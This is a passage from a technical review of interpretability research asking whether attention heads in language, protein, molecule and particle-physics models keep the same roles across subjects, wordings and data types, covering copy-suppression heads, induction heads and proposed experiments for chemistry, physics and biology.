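### A head that suppresses copying in general

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) argue in *Copy Suppression* that L10H7, one of the two GPT-2 heads that Ortu and colleagues boosted, has one main role across GPT-2's whole training distribution. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers start to predict "love" because the word has already appeared. L10H7 detects this prediction, attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. Their examples from web text include a company ("Adobe"), a city ("Beijing") and a drug ("cocaine").

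Part of the evidence comes from the weights of L10H7, so it doesn't depend on a choice of prompts. McDougall and colleagues tested every token in GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000. For 84.7% of them, attending to the token puts that same token among the ten whose scores L10H7 lowers most. In the head's QK circuit, for 95.7% of tokens, a query that carries a prediction of the token matches that token's key better than any other key. Since these patterns hold for most of the vocabulary, they probably hold for most of the words in any one subject.

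They also measured how much of the head's behavior the rule explains. They removed everything L10H7 does except copy suppression, then compared the result with removing the head's direct effect on the output altogether:

effect explained = 1 − D(only copy suppression kept) / D(head removed)

D measures how far the model's predictions move from those of the intact model, averaged over a large sample of web text. The result was 76.9% overall and 88.1% in the 1% of cases where removing the head mattered most.

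These are averages over web text. McDougall and colleagues say they don't explain exactly when or how strongly the head acts in different contexts. A subject that makes up 1% of web text could be an exception and hardly change the average. The unexplained 23% could also be concentrated in a few subjects.

If the head's rule is general, boosting it should raise true answers in every subject where the model knows the truth.

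### Sorting the prompts into 26 categories

Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*. They sorted the 10,000 GPT-2 prompts from Ortu and colleagues into 26 categories with an automatic classifier from Nvidia, then boosted heads L10H7 and L11H10 with α = 5 and counted the answers in each category. They call this boosting "ablation", so when they say ablation is ineffective in some domains, they mean strengthening heads, not removing them.

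More than half of the prompts fell into "Autos and Vehicles" and "Computers and Electronics", and three categories had none. After boosting, true answers outnumbered copied ones only in those two categories and "Internet and Telecom". In the others, the model still gave the copied answer most of the time. Dotsinski and colleagues found that the heads contributing most in the under-represented categories differed slightly from those in the original study. They concluded that which heads take on these specialised roles depends on the domain.

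The classifier's model card, *NemoCurator Domain Classifier*, lists Science and Health among its 26 classes. Neither is among the three empty categories, and copied answers still won in both. Dotsinski and colleagues don't discuss either category in their text. Twenty-one categories shared less than half of the prompts, so these two may have held very few. CounterFact consists mostly of facts about places, languages, organisations and people, so a prompt labelled Science may not require scientific knowledge.

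A second dataset, MQuAKE, covers arts, sports and law much better, but too few of its samples were usable to support firm conclusions. GPT-2 small completed only about 500 of the 8,346 samples correctly, and further filtering left 228. Boosting changed "Computers and Electronics" from 2 true and 7 copied answers to 8 true and 1 copied. Most categories changed little, and in "People and Society" copied answers became more common.

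Dotsinski and colleagues also repeated the main experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model.

| Model | Heads boosted (α = 5) | True answers before | True answers after | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | L10H7, L11H10 | 4% | 50% | Ortu and colleagues |
| GPT-2 small, prompts refiltered | L10H7, L11H10 | 5% | 46% | Dotsinski and colleagues |
| Pythia-6.9B | L17H28, L20H18, L21H8 | 30% | 50% | Ortu and colleagues |
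| Llama 3.1 8B | L28H15, L31H14 | 15% | 22% | Dotsinski and colleagues |

Only one Llama head, L27H20, had a large Δcofa, and it favoured copying. Switching it off was about as ineffective as boosting the other two. Llama may spread this function over more heads, or logit attribution may have missed the important ones. We can't tell from the Llama result whether a head keeps its role across subjects, because the method found no strong suppressing head to track across them.

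The table has a second row because the original data were flawed. Ortu and colleagues intended to keep only facts that the model completes correctly when the prompt contains no false statement, but Dotsinski and colleagues found that GPT-2 small ranked the true token first for only 5,179 of the 10,000 prompts. They built a cleaner set of 6,098 prompts for most of their tests, but used the original 10,000 for the analysis by category. This weakens the analysis, because if a category contains many facts that GPT-2 doesn't know, true answers will stay rare there however well the boosted heads suppress the copy.

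### Answers hidden in the question

In the two large categories among the three where boosting worked, nearly all the prompts ask which company makes a product, and the product's name usually begins with the company's name, as in "Honda Aviator" or "Microsoft Office 2007". The model can answer these correctly without recalling anything. Prompts in "Arts and Entertainment" tend to ask for a celebrity's citizenship or a film's original language, and the question doesn't contain the answer.

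Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* that 62.3% of the prompts in the GPT-2 dataset leak the true answer in the name of the thing they ask about. When they boosted the two heads at α = 10, which worked slightly better than 5 in their tests, GPT-2 gave the true answer on 71% of the prompts with a leak and 23% of the rest. Without a leak, 45% of its answers were neither the true token nor the copied one.

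These two rates can produce a large difference between subjects even if the heads behave identically in both. Suppose 95% of car prompts leak the answer and 10% of film prompts do. The expected share of true answers is then

- cars: 0.95 × 71% + 0.05 × 23% ≈ 69%
- films: 0.10 × 71% + 0.90 × 23% ≈ 28%

If leaked answers drove the results, true answers would win for cars, and copied answers would probably win for films. Dotsinski and colleagues found much the same pattern across categories and give leaked answers as a possible explanation. They say they can't tell how much of the difference comes from leaks, the topic or the task, because the task also varies with the category.

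Leaks matter less in Pythia-6.9B, where only 28.6% of prompts have a leaked answer. The share is probably lower because a larger model can recall more facts, so fewer of the prompts that passed its filter were easy. On prompts without a leak, boosting raised the share of true answers from about 30% to about 40%.

Counting which answer wins can also be misleading, because a head can act with the same strength in two subjects and change the winner in only one. Suppose the boosted heads lower the copied token's logit by 6 in every prompt. In a car prompt, the copied token starts at 16 and the true token, "Honda", starts at 12 because other heads copy it from the product's name. Boosting lowers the copied token to 10, so the true token wins. In a film prompt, the copied token also falls from 16 to 10, but it still wins because the true token starts at 8.

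### Does the type of answer matter more than the topic?

Campregher and colleagues also compared Δcofa across categories, which avoids the problem of counting winners. They used GPT-4o to label each type of prompt by what it asks about and what kind of answer it needs, and checked the labels by hand. Then they compared slices of 124 prompts that differed in only one of these labels. For example, the prompts in two slices might all need a location as the answer, but ask about people in one slice and organisations in the other.

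In GPT-2 small, changing the category of the answer altered the heads' scores far more than changing the category of the thing asked about. But each of the most influential heads favoured the same kind of answer in every category, and only the strength varied. L10H7 and L11H10 favoured the true answer, and the four copying heads favoured the copied one.

Pythia-6.9B gave a different picture. Some of its influential heads were steady across categories, but others had a large effect in one category and almost none in the next:

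- L16H17 favoured copying for organisations and had little effect elsewhere, while L19H31 did roughly the reverse.
- L20H18, the head that most strongly favours true answers overall, was effective for locations and languages but not for organisations.
- L24H5 favoured copying when the answer was a location and the true fact when the answer was a language. For organisations it had little effect either way.

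L24H5 had a mean Δcofa of only 0.03 over the whole dataset, so ranking heads by their average would have missed it. But the standard deviation across prompts was 0.78, which means that it often had a sizeable effect on individual prompts. If the spread within a slice of 124 prompts is similar, the standard error of the slice's average is 0.78 / √124, or about 0.07, so chance is unlikely to explain a large difference between two slices.

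Campregher and colleagues also applied SVD to these heads, with mixed results. The words for L20H18 were clearly about places and languages, which matches where the head is effective. The words for L21H7, which favours true answers for organisations, were about food, clothing and hobbies. Those for L24H5 were geographical, and almost all related to English-speaking Commonwealth countries. The words for L15H17, the strongest copying head, were mostly grammatical and not tied to any subject, and Yu and colleagues also found no subject in the words for their copying head. The lists also can't show whether a head raises or lowers its words, because reversing the signs of both directions in a channel leaves the matrix unchanged.

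Campregher and colleagues propose that heads become more specialised as models grow, based on comparing GPT-2 small with Pythia-6.9B. These models also differ in architecture and training data, and the researchers say that confirming the idea would require testing several sizes within one model family. They measured how a head's direct contribution varies by category, but they didn't boost heads separately in each category, so they don't know how much the model's answers depend on a head in a given category.

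### Do the heads suppress only false statements?

L10H7 and L11H10 suppress copying whether or not the copied word is true, as McDougall and colleagues' account of L10H7 predicts. Campregher and colleagues replaced every false statement in the prompts with the true one, as in "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Apple. iPhone was developed by". If the heads recognised falsehoods, boosting them should do no harm on these prompts. But as α rose, GPT-2's share of correct answers fell below 90% at α = 5 and below 70% at α = 10. Pythia-6.9B's share also fell below 70% at α = 10, usually because it answered "the" or "also" instead.

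In a third replication, *Reproducibility Study of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, Wiegman, Perotti and colleagues (2025) confirmed in GPT-2 that the competition takes place mainly in later layers and depends on a small set of heads. Boosting several of the heads that favour true answers had a more than additive effect, and also suppressing the copying heads increased it further. But Wiegman and colleagues reached a somewhat different conclusion about the heads that favour true answers, describing them as "copy regulators" that penalise copying false information and reward copying true information.

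That is hard to reconcile with the experiment on true statements, where boosting the heads reduced correct copying. Prompts that leak the true answer may partly explain the conflict. In "Redefine: Honda Aviator was developed by Toyota. Honda Aviator was developed by", the model can copy "Toyota" from the false statement or "Honda" from the product's name. Suppressing "Toyota" makes "Honda" more likely, so the heads appear to promote copying the true answer even if they act only on the token the model was about to copy.

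The three replications reach the same basic finding, but they aren't independent. ML Anthology, an index of machine learning papers, lists Maria Heuss as a co-author of all three. They also start from the same study and rely heavily on the same GPT-2 prompts, so a quirk in those prompts could affect all of them.

### Different roles, or one operation on different prompts?

The results could mean that heads change roles with the subject, so that a head that suppresses copying in prompts about car makers does something else, or nothing, in prompts about films. They could also mean that each head performs one fixed operation and its measured effect varies because the prompts vary.

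The evidence favours the view that the two suppressing heads in GPT-2 small do the same thing in every subject. The weights of L10H7 implement the same rule for almost the whole vocabulary, and neither head switched between favouring remembered facts and favouring copied ones from one category to another. Both heads reduce the copying of true statements as well as false ones. The best evidence that their role changes is that boosting them failed in most of the 26 categories, but leaked answers and facts the model didn't know could explain much of that.

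Copy suppression should also vary in strength between prompts, because L10H7 responds to what earlier layers predict and does more when they predict the copied word strongly. McDougall and colleagues saw this on a task where GPT-2 completes a sentence with the right person's name. After they removed the three main heads that copy the name, L10H7 and L11H10 had less to suppress, which accounted for 39% of the model's recovery.

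Suppose, as a simplified example, that L10H7 always lowers a copied word's logit by a tenth of the value that earlier layers have given it. If that value is 12 for companies and 6 for languages, the head lowers it by 1.2 and 0.6 respectively. Δcofa would differ by a factor of two even though the head follows the same rule. A researcher could check for this by plotting suppression against the incoming logit separately for each subject. If the points for companies and languages fall on one curve, the head is doing the same thing in both.

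Several properties of prompts could change the incoming logit or the strength of the true answer. Yu and colleagues found that models recall a capital more often when the country is common in the training data, and are less likely to copy a city that is common there. Ortu and colleagues found that models give the true answer more often when the true and false tokens have similar meanings. Wording can matter even more. When Dotsinski and colleagues turned the second sentence into a question ("What company developed iPhone?"), GPT-2 small gave the true answer on 49.8% of prompts without boosting, compared with 5% for the original format. The question set was a different selection of prompts, but the gap is about as large as the one boosting produced. If the prompts for one subject are more familiar or less repetitive than those for another, the heads will appear to differ.

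The fixed-operation reading is weaker for Pythia-6.9B. L24H5 favours the copied token for locations and the true one for languages, which a general suppressor of copying should not do. The operation could still be fixed but tied to particular content. For instance, a head that always promotes words connected with English-speaking countries would favour whichever answer was more often such a word, so the sign of its score would depend on how the dataset pairs true and false answers. Swapping the true and false answers in each prompt would test this, because L24H5's score should reverse if it responds to the words themselves.

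Leaked answers might also change a head's sign. A copying head favours the false token when it attends to the false statement, but it favours the true token when it attends to a product name that contains the answer. Campregher and colleagues report the leaked-answer split separately from the category comparison, so leaks could account for some of the variation between categories.

There is also good evidence that some heads store knowledge about a single subject. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) compares two heads in GPT-2 small, L9H8 and L10H0, which both carry a country's name to the end of a prompt about its capital. The OV matrix of L9H8 turns some countries' names into their capitals, even when its input is just the country's embedding, the vector that represents the name before any layer processes it. L10H0 cannot do this,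 and it is active in many tasks, including some that the model solves from the context alone. It is also one of the four copying heads that Ortu and colleagues found.

L9H8 maps countries to capitals, which doesn't help with a prompt about proteins, so its importance must vary with the subject. L10H0 moves words around regardless of their meaning, so it could matter in any subject. Testing only prompts about capitals would show that both heads are important, but not that one of them would transfer to other subjects. The same model can contain both kinds of head, so a finding about one head is weak evidence about heads in general.

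### What a science version would have to control

Campregher and colleagues suggest building datasets in other domains, such as science and technology, as future work. Leaked answers would be a particular problem there, because scientific names often describe what they refer to. Consider three invented prompts:

- "Redefine: Sodium chloride contains the metal copper. Sodium chloride contains the metal"
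- "Redefine: Ohm's law is named after Volta. Ohm's law is named after"
- "Redefine: Insulin comes from the liver. Insulin comes from the"

The chemistry and physics prompts contain their true answers, "sodium" and "Ohm", but the biology prompt doesn't contain "pancreas". If a researcher boosted L10H7 and L11H10 in GPT-2 small, and the rates that Campregher and colleagues measured held for these prompts, true answers would reach about 71% in chemistry and physics and 23% in biology. The researcher could mistake this gap for evidence that the heads don't work in biology. Replacing "sodium chloride" with "table salt" removes the answer from the chemistry prompt, and the physics prompt could ask about a discovery that isn't named after anyone.

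The type of answer is harder to control. These prompts ask for a metal, a person and an organ, and the results for GPT-2 and Pythia suggest that this difference alone would change the scores of many heads. A researcher could ask for a surname every time, such as who discovered radium, the electron or penicillin, but a model could answer these history questions without knowing any chemistry, physics or biology. Questions that need that knowledge tend to have answers specific to the subject, such as elements, particles and organs. Some of the difference between subjects may therefore come from the type of answer, and no choice of prompts would remove this effect completely.

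## What has been found in chemistry, physics, biology and medicine?

Nobody seems to have published a head-by-head test across chemistry, physics and biology, although the questions for one already exist. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, covers 57 subjects. GPQA contains graduate-level questions in exactly these three sciences, and SciBench and ScienceQA also label their questions by subject. The nearest experiments on text compare other fields, or study parts of the model that are larger or smaller than a head.

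*Unveiling Hidden Collaboration within Mixture-of-Experts in Large Language Models* (2025) comes closest to a full comparison across subjects. In a mixture-of-experts model, many small networks called experts replace each MLP block, and each token passes through only a few of them. The researchers counted how often each expert was active on text from mathematics, computer science, physics, law and psychology. They then pruned the model for one field at a time and measured its accuracy on every field. Pruning for law reduced accuracy the most, and pruning for physics reduced it relatively little. Because experts aren't attention heads, these results don't show whether heads divide by field in the same way.

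*Pruning as a Domain-specific LLM Extractor* (2024) compares two versions of LLaMA2-7B, each with half its weights removed, one to suit healthcare text and the other to suit legal text. The two versions shared as little as 35% of the weights in a matrix. Since each version keeps half, identical versions would share 50% and unrelated ones 25%, so even the lowest overlap is well above chance. Attention matrices overlapped less than MLP matrices, which the paper interprets as a sign that attention is more domain-specific. But each attention matrix serves all 32 heads in its layer, so the difference could come from a few heads or from all of them.

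A researcher who compares heads across MMLU subjects could mistake a shared answer format for shared knowledge. *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (2025) reports that a handful of heads account for most of a model's MMLU score. When the researchers removed these heads from a pared-down model, accuracy fell to random guessing, but scores on other knowledge tests stayed the same. In Llama-3.1-8B, one such head was enough to reach over 66% accuracy. The heads probably help the model choose an answer letter, not recall facts. Every MMLU subject uses the same lettered answers, so the same heads would probably rank highest for chemistry, physics and biology.

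### Medical terms and materials-science terms

The best evidence from technical text comes from Keng and Sun (2026), in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*. They looked for components of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 1,024 attention heads and 32 MLP blocks, that recognise specialist terms in medicine and materials science. Each question gave the model a term in context and asked whether a layperson would probably fail to understand it, with "A" for yes and "B" for no. The medical terms came from patient records and the materials-science terms from research abstracts. Each field had 2,990 questions, and the right answer was "yes" for half of them, so guessing scores 50%.

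Keng and Sun used logit attribution to score each component as if it were the whole model. For example, if a head adds 0.3 to the logit for "A" (jargon) and 0.1 to the logit for "B" when the term is "hydromyelia", a spinal cord condition, its answer is "jargon", which is correct. A head's accuracy is the share of questions it gets right in this way.

A component could do well on both sets because it is good at yes/no questions in general. To control for this, Keng and Sun put questions from BoolQ, a reading-comprehension test with yes/no answers, in the same format. They kept only components that ranked in the top 50 for both kinds of jargon and outside the top 50 for BoolQ. Eight attention heads and the MLP block of layer 19 passed.

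| Component | Medical jargon | Materials-science jargon | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| L20H10 | 56.2% | 76.9% | 50.5% |
| L18H26 | 55.3% | 73.5% | 53.9% |
| L29H16 | 53.2% | 67.3% | 53.3% |
| L15H11 | 55.2% | 61.9% | 53.1% |
| L26H4 | 53.7% | 60.7% | 44.8% |
| L19H5 | 57.1% | 60.5% | 34.9% |
| MLP block 19 | 59.8% | 59.5% | 53.2% |
| L26H27 | 57.0% | 59.0% | 51.0% |
| L21H18 | 57.8% | 58.9% | 50.1% |
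| Whole model | 58.8% | 73.9% | 81.6% |

Keng and Sun identify two attention heads, L20H10 and L18H26, as the strongest candidates for capturing a general notion of jargon. On materials science, each head alone does about as well as the whole model.

Nine components are more than chance would produce. Two unrelated top-50 lists drawn from 1,056 components would share about 2.4, and about 2.3 of those would pass the BoolQ filter. But the other 41 of the 50 best medical components were excluded because they ranked lower on materials science or ranked highly on BoolQ.

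The medical results are also weak. The whole model scores only 58.8%, so there is little medical ability for a head to share. With 2,990 questions, the standard error of an accuracy near 50% is about 0.9 points, so if all 1,056 components were guessing, the best would still score about 53%. L29H16 scores barely above that, while L20H10 and L18H26 score well above it.

In the materials-science questions, the jargon terms are phrases that experts marked, some of them several words long, while the ordinary terms are single words. A head could therefore score well by responding to the length of a term rather than to whether it is jargon. This could also explain why the accuracies are so much higher than on the medical set.

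Keng and Sun also removed components, but only on the medical tasks. In a second task, where the model had to choose the right definition of a term from five options, accuracy fell to chance after they removed the 20 best components, much faster than when they removed random ones. On the jargon question, removing the best components did about as little damage as removing random ones, so the model doesn't seem to depend much on any small set of heads for that question, even in medicine.

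The study shows that a head's output can favour the right answer in two technical fields. Of the four senses of a fixed role, this is evidence about output, not about attention or transferable content. Two heads in one model, tested on one question, also can't show how common such heads are.

Keng and Sun also kept the subject the same and changed the training, by repeating the analysis on Llama-3.1-8B-UltraMedical, a version of the model with extra training on medical text. The two models ranked their components similarly, with a rank agreement of 0.72 on definitions and 0.59 on the jargon question, where 1 means identical. The extra training changed how strongly components contributed more than it changed which ones mattered. The medical version was also worse at identifying jargon, because it labelled many ordinary words as jargon. Head L30H27 is among the best for choosing definitions,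 but in the medical version it pushed the model to call "tablet" and "addiction" jargon, and setting its weight to zero corrected both answers. Since both tasks are medical, the subject can't explain why the head helped with one and hurt the other.

### What an average over heads conceals

*Sci-ρ* (Azmi, Hanif and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built from 606 problem templates in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biology and computer science, in seven languages. Every problem includes an image. For each science, the paper reports how much Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, an open model that takes images and text, attends to the image as it writes its answer. This measurement doesn't show whether individual heads keep the same function across the sciences.

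For each token the model generates, they averaged the attention weights over all the heads in the final layer. Call the average weight per image token A_I and the average weight per text token A_T. Their measure is then

image attention ratio = A_I / (A_I + A_T)

They averaged the ratio again over all the problems in a subject. The main result was a difference between languages, with the ratio lowest in Chinese and highest in Kazakh and Hindi.

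The first average removes any information about individual heads. Suppose the final layer had two heads. In chemistry, the first gives each image token a weight of 0.006 and the second gives it 0.002. In physics, the weights are reversed. The average is 0.004 in both subjects, and if each text token also gets 0.004, the ratio is 0.5 in both, even though the heads have swapped roles. In a layer with many heads, one head could also change completely and barely affect the average.

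Even a real difference between subjects would be hard to interpret. In English, the model answers 83.6% of chemistry problems correctly but only 53.5% of biology problems, and biology has only 23 templates, compared with 195 in physics. A different ratio in biology could therefore come from harder questions or a few unusual pictures. It would be better to use the same benchmark to compute the ratio separately for each head, on templates of matched difficulty.

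### Induction heads in protein models

Other researchers study models trained on scientific data instead of text about science, and protein language models are the best example. A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which there are 20 standard kinds. Biologists write the chain as a string of letters, and the model learns to predict hidden letters. Many proteins contain the same segment twice, so a model can often predict a hidden amino acid by looking at the other copy, although the copies collect mutations as they evolve and no longer match exactly.

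Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Meets Biology*, studied how two such models, ESM-3 and ESM-C, complete repeats. They used three kinds of sequence:

- random amino acids with one segment repeated exactly
- natural proteins with an exact repeat
- natural proteins with an approximate repeat, in which up to half the positions differ

Both models found over 99% of the hidden amino acids in exact repeats and about 79% in approximate ones.

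To find the circuit for each kind, they scored every head and MLP block with a version of attribution patching. The partner sequence replaced each amino acid in the intact copy with its most likely evolutionary substitute, which breaks the repeat but keeps the sequence biologically similar. They then kept the highest-scoring components, set the rest to their values on the partner sequence, and measured how much of the performance survived:

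F = (L_circuit − L_none) / (L_full − L_none)

L is the average log probability of the right amino acid, measured with only the circuit intact, with no component intact, and with the full model intact. F is the circuit's gain in L over having no component intact, divided by the full model's gain. If the three values of L were −0.4, −3.1 and −0.1, F would be 2.7 / 3.0 = 0.9. Pomerants and colleagues accepted a circuit once F passed 0.85. In ESM-3, this took about 14% of components for exact repeats and 17% for approximate ones. In ESM-C, it took about 25% for every kind of repeat.

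The circuit for approximate repeats contained most of the components of the two circuits for exact repeats, and worked at least as well as they did on exact repeats. The two smaller circuits didn't fully recover performance on approximate repeats. The models therefore seem to use a shared set of components for every kind of repeat and add others when mutations make the match harder.

Different samples of data give different circuits, so Pomerants and colleagues repeated the search five times and kept the heads that appeared in at least four runs. This left 149 of the 1,152 heads in ESM-3 and 102 of the 648 in ESM-C. They described each head with a set of measurements and sorted the heads with k-means, an algorithm that groups items with similar measurements. The most important were:

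- **Induction score:** half of it measures attention between matching positions in the two copies, and the other half measures whether the head promotes the amino acid it attends to most.
- **Relative position score:** this is high when a head's strongest attention falls at a consistent distance from the current position, such as three places back.
- **Amino-acid bias:** this compares how a head spreads its attention over the 20 amino acids with how often each one occurs in the data.

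The other measurements covered how sharply a head focuses, whether it focuses more inside repeats, how much it attends to the ends of the sequence, and how much it contributes to the prediction.

| Kind of head | ESM-3 | ESM-C | Where in the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative position | 99 | 62 | All layers |
| Amino-acid preference | 43 | 28 | Middle and later layers |
| Induction | 7 | 12 | Middle and later layers |

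The grouping depends partly on the researchers' choices. They defined the measurements after inspecting attention maps by eye, and for ESM-C one of the two standard checks favoured two groups instead of three. They chose three to separate the relative-position heads from those with an amino-acid preference.

Induction heads are few, but they have the largest direct effect of the three types. On the researchers' scale, an induction head's average influence on the output was 40.9 in ESM-3, compared with 8.5 for heads with an amino-acid preference and 2.6 for relative-position heads. Relative-position heads work indirectly, by helping later components line up the two copies. In the middle layers, induction heads are the first heads to raise the score of the correct amino acid, and MLP blocks refine the prediction near the end.

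The importance of the induction heads also changed within this single domain. Pomerants and colleagues took exact repeats and gradually mutated one copy. The heads' contribution stayed level or rose at first, then dropped sharply at a mutation rate of 30% to 40% for segments of 10 amino acids and 75% to 80% for segments of 30. A researcher who compared short repeats from one protein family with long repeats from another could find that the same heads matter in one family but hardly matter in the other, although the operation is the same.

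Induction heads occur in both text models and protein models, which suggests that copying from an earlier match is useful for many kinds of data. But finding the same kind of head in two models is weaker evidence for a fixed role than finding one head that does the same job in two domains. The protein results don't show whether an induction head in Llama would find a repeat in a protein. General language models can read amino-acid letters as text, so researchers could test this by giving one model repeated protein segments and repeated English phrases and scoring the same heads on both.

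The protein heads also differ from text induction heads in where they attend. ESM models process the whole sequence at once, so a head can attend to later positions as well as earlier ones. It attends to the position that matches the hidden one, whereas a text induction head attends to the token after the previous match. The heads with an amino-acid preference appear to reflect the protein data, so the two kinds of model share only part of their mechanism.

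### Molecules and particle jets

Chemists often write molecules as strings in a notation called SMILES. Parentheses mark branches, as in CC(C)C, and matching digits mark where a ring closes, as in C1CCCCC1 for cyclohexane. A model that generates valid molecules has to close every bracket and ring it opens.

*Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers* (2025) studies a transformer that generates molecules as strings. It traces ring closure to two heads with complementary jobs and branch closure to one head. With a random head removed, about 90% of the generated molecules were still valid. Removing one of the two ring heads lowered validity by a further 10.7%, so the model has other ways to find the right ring-closure digit. Removing the other ring head, L1H2, left the model unable to enforce the rules of the notation.

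The heads that do this kind of job vary between models. *SMolLM* (2026) tests two small molecule models that run the same four heads over the string eight times. In the larger model, removing one head from one pass cut the share of valid molecules by 23 points, mostly through bracket errors. Removing the whole first pass, which includes that head, lowered the share by only 0.5 points. The model can apparently do without that pass, but running the rest of the pass without the head seems to lead to errors. In the smaller model, several heads shared the work, and the head whose removal hurt most changed from one training run to another.

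These heads handle the grammar of a notation, which is a narrower skill than chemistry. Text and code also have brackets, so it would be useful to know whether a head in a general model that matches brackets in code also matches them in SMILES strings. Neither study tests this, because their models process only molecules.

In physics, the closest work is on Particle Transformer, a model that classifies jets by which particle produced them. A jet is a spray of particles from a collision at an accelerator such as the Large Hadron Collider. Wang, Gandrakota and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Transformers for Jet Tagging*, found that nearly all of the model's attention weights are close to 0 or 1, so each particle attends to at most one other. When a top quark decays in a way that produces a lepton (an electron or a muon), heads in the trained model attend to the lepton much more than heads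 with random weights do. In other decays, some heads link particles only within a cluster and others only between clusters.

This is weak evidence that heads change their roles between decays, which are only a mild change of domain. Wang and colleagues studied only the final layer, and their plotted examples come mostly from different heads for different decays, with only head 6 appearing twice. They report how attention is distributed for each type of jet, but they don't follow each head from one type to the next. The small weights that look like zeros in the attention maps also matter, because accuracy fell from 86.1% to 77.0% when they forced every particle to attend to just one other.

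The model's design also determines part of what its heads do. Each head adds a term to its attention scores that depends on physical quantities for a pair of particles, such as the angle between them and their combined mass. A head that seems to have learned some physics may therefore get part of its behaviour from this built-in term, which standard language models don't have.

### Text heads at work on other data

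*Borrowed Geometry* (Bektursun, 2026) examined the same heads on text and on other data. It used layers 24 to 29 of Google's Gemma 4 31B, keeping the weights learned from text frozen. A small trainable interface converted other data into vectors that the layers could process and decoded the result. On the simplest tasks, the interface had about 113,000 parameters, compared with billions in the frozen layers.

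The six layers have 192 heads. Bektursun first measured how strongly each head attends to earlier occurrences of the current word in 95 English sentences. He then trained the interface on four tasks with strings of bits: copying, recalling paired items, adding binary numbers, and predicting a simple grid pattern called Rule 90. For each task, he removed one head at a time. For five heads, removal did the most or second-most damage on at least one task, and four of these were also among the 38 strongest word-matching heads on English text. If the two measures were unrelated, the probability of all four being in that group would be about 1 in 750. It rises to 0.013 after allowing for other measures and cut-offs he could have chosen.

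He then tested L26H28, one of the four, on a simulated robot task with cubes. The test used only layer 26 and a controller that had learned from recorded data. Removing L26H28 cut the success rate from 63.3% to 10.0%. Removing L26H5, a head in the same layer that rarely matches words, cut it only to 46.7%.

Several of Bektursun's own checks weaken this result:

- Three other heads in layer 26 did more damage than L26H28 when he removed them.
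- Over five training runs, L26H28 did 1.8 times as much damage as L26H5 on average, compared with 3.2 times in the first run.
- Against a control head with output weights of similar size, the ratio was only 1.2.
- Within layer 26, heads that match words more strongly tended to do less damage.
- On another simulated robot task, the four heads were no more important than the control heads.

He also used activation patching on the bit tasks to test whether the heads' outputs transfer between inputs. Patching never made the model give the other input's answer more often than chance. Patching L27H2 did reduce correct recall from 94% to 56%, while patching a control head changed nothing. The model needs L27H2 for recall, but the head's output doesn't carry the answer by itself. With only the four heads kept and the other 188 removed, the model performed at chance on every bit task.

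Bektursun concludes that heads which match words in text are unusually likely to matter on other data, but leaves open whether they compute the same thing there. His design can't settle this, because he measured attention on the text and importance on the other data, and didn't compare the same measure across both. The interface could also learn to present bits in a form that suits the frozen heads, so success may depend on the interface as well as on the heads' fixed behaviour. Measuring L26H28's attention to matching items in the bit strings, as he did for words, would be a better test.

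The frozen layers did poorly at matching brackets, which single heads do in the molecule models. On a task with two kinds of bracket, their best error was 2.7%, compared with 0.11% for a small transformer trained from scratch. Text training apparently didn't give these six layers every useful operation in a form that works on other data.

### The missing experiment

To answer the question for chemistry, physics and biology, researchers would have to follow the heads of one general model through one function that all three subjects need. Comparing two things by weight is a possible choice:

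- "Heavier of the two, carbon or uranium:"
- "Heavier of the two, electron or proton:"
- "Heavier of the two, kidney or liver:"
- "Heavier of the two, bicycle or truck:"

Changing "Heavier" to "Lighter" gives each prompt a partner with the opposite answer. The right answer is always one of the two names in the prompt, so it can be copied equally easily in every subject. The answers are also of a similar type, which matters because Campregher and colleagues found that some heads' effects vary with answer type. The right answer should come first in half the prompts, because otherwise a head that only copies the last name could appear to have subject knowledge.

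The fourth prompt is a control. Heads that matter for all three sciences might be used for comparisons of any kind, and only an everyday set can distinguish them from heads specific to science, much as BoolQ did in the jargon study.

The procedure for scoring heads, comparing rankings and measuring noise would be the same as for any other domains. One useful addition comes from *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026), which removes a head at every token position and measures how far the log probability of the right answer falls. The head's selectivity is then

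selectivity = damage in the target group − largest damage in any other group

Here are invented results for four heads, with chemistry as the target:

| Head | Chemistry | Physics | Biology | Everyday objects | Selectivity for chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| D | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

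Head A is a chemistry head, at least for this function. Heads B, C and D all have a selectivity of zero, but B matters for all three sciences, C matters for any comparison, and D does nothing, so the full row of damages is more informative than the selectivity score. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible* also removes all 31 combinations of the five most selective heads, which would show whether a head that looks unimportant has a backup.

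Activation patching between subjects would test whether head B does the same thing in each science, which damage alone can't show. If head B's output from the "Heavier" physics prompt changes the answer to the "Lighter" chemistry prompt from "carbon" to "uranium", the head carries the direction of the comparison in a form that works in both subjects.

A smaller experiment could start from the jargon study, in which two attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, L20H10 and L18H26, favoured the right answer in medicine and materials science. It could repeat the test with terms from chemistry, physics and biology, using ordinary terms of equal length for comparison, and measure how removing the two heads affects the results in each subject.

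## Do heads keep their roles when only the wording, language or image style changes?

If a head behaves differently on chemistry and biology prompts, the subject may not be the cause, because a head's behavior can also change when the subject stays the same. Several groups have measured this change by keeping the task fixed and varying the prompt's wording, its language or the style of an image. The amount of change depended heavily on which heads they examined.

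### Repeating a name

The best-known circuit in GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The researchers who mapped it in 2023 described it as finding the names, discarding any name that appears twice, and outputting the one that is left. Duplicate token heads and induction heads detect that "John" has already appeared. S-inhibition heads (the S stands for the subject, John) use this to steer the name mover heads away from "John", so the name mover heads attend to "Mary" and copy it.

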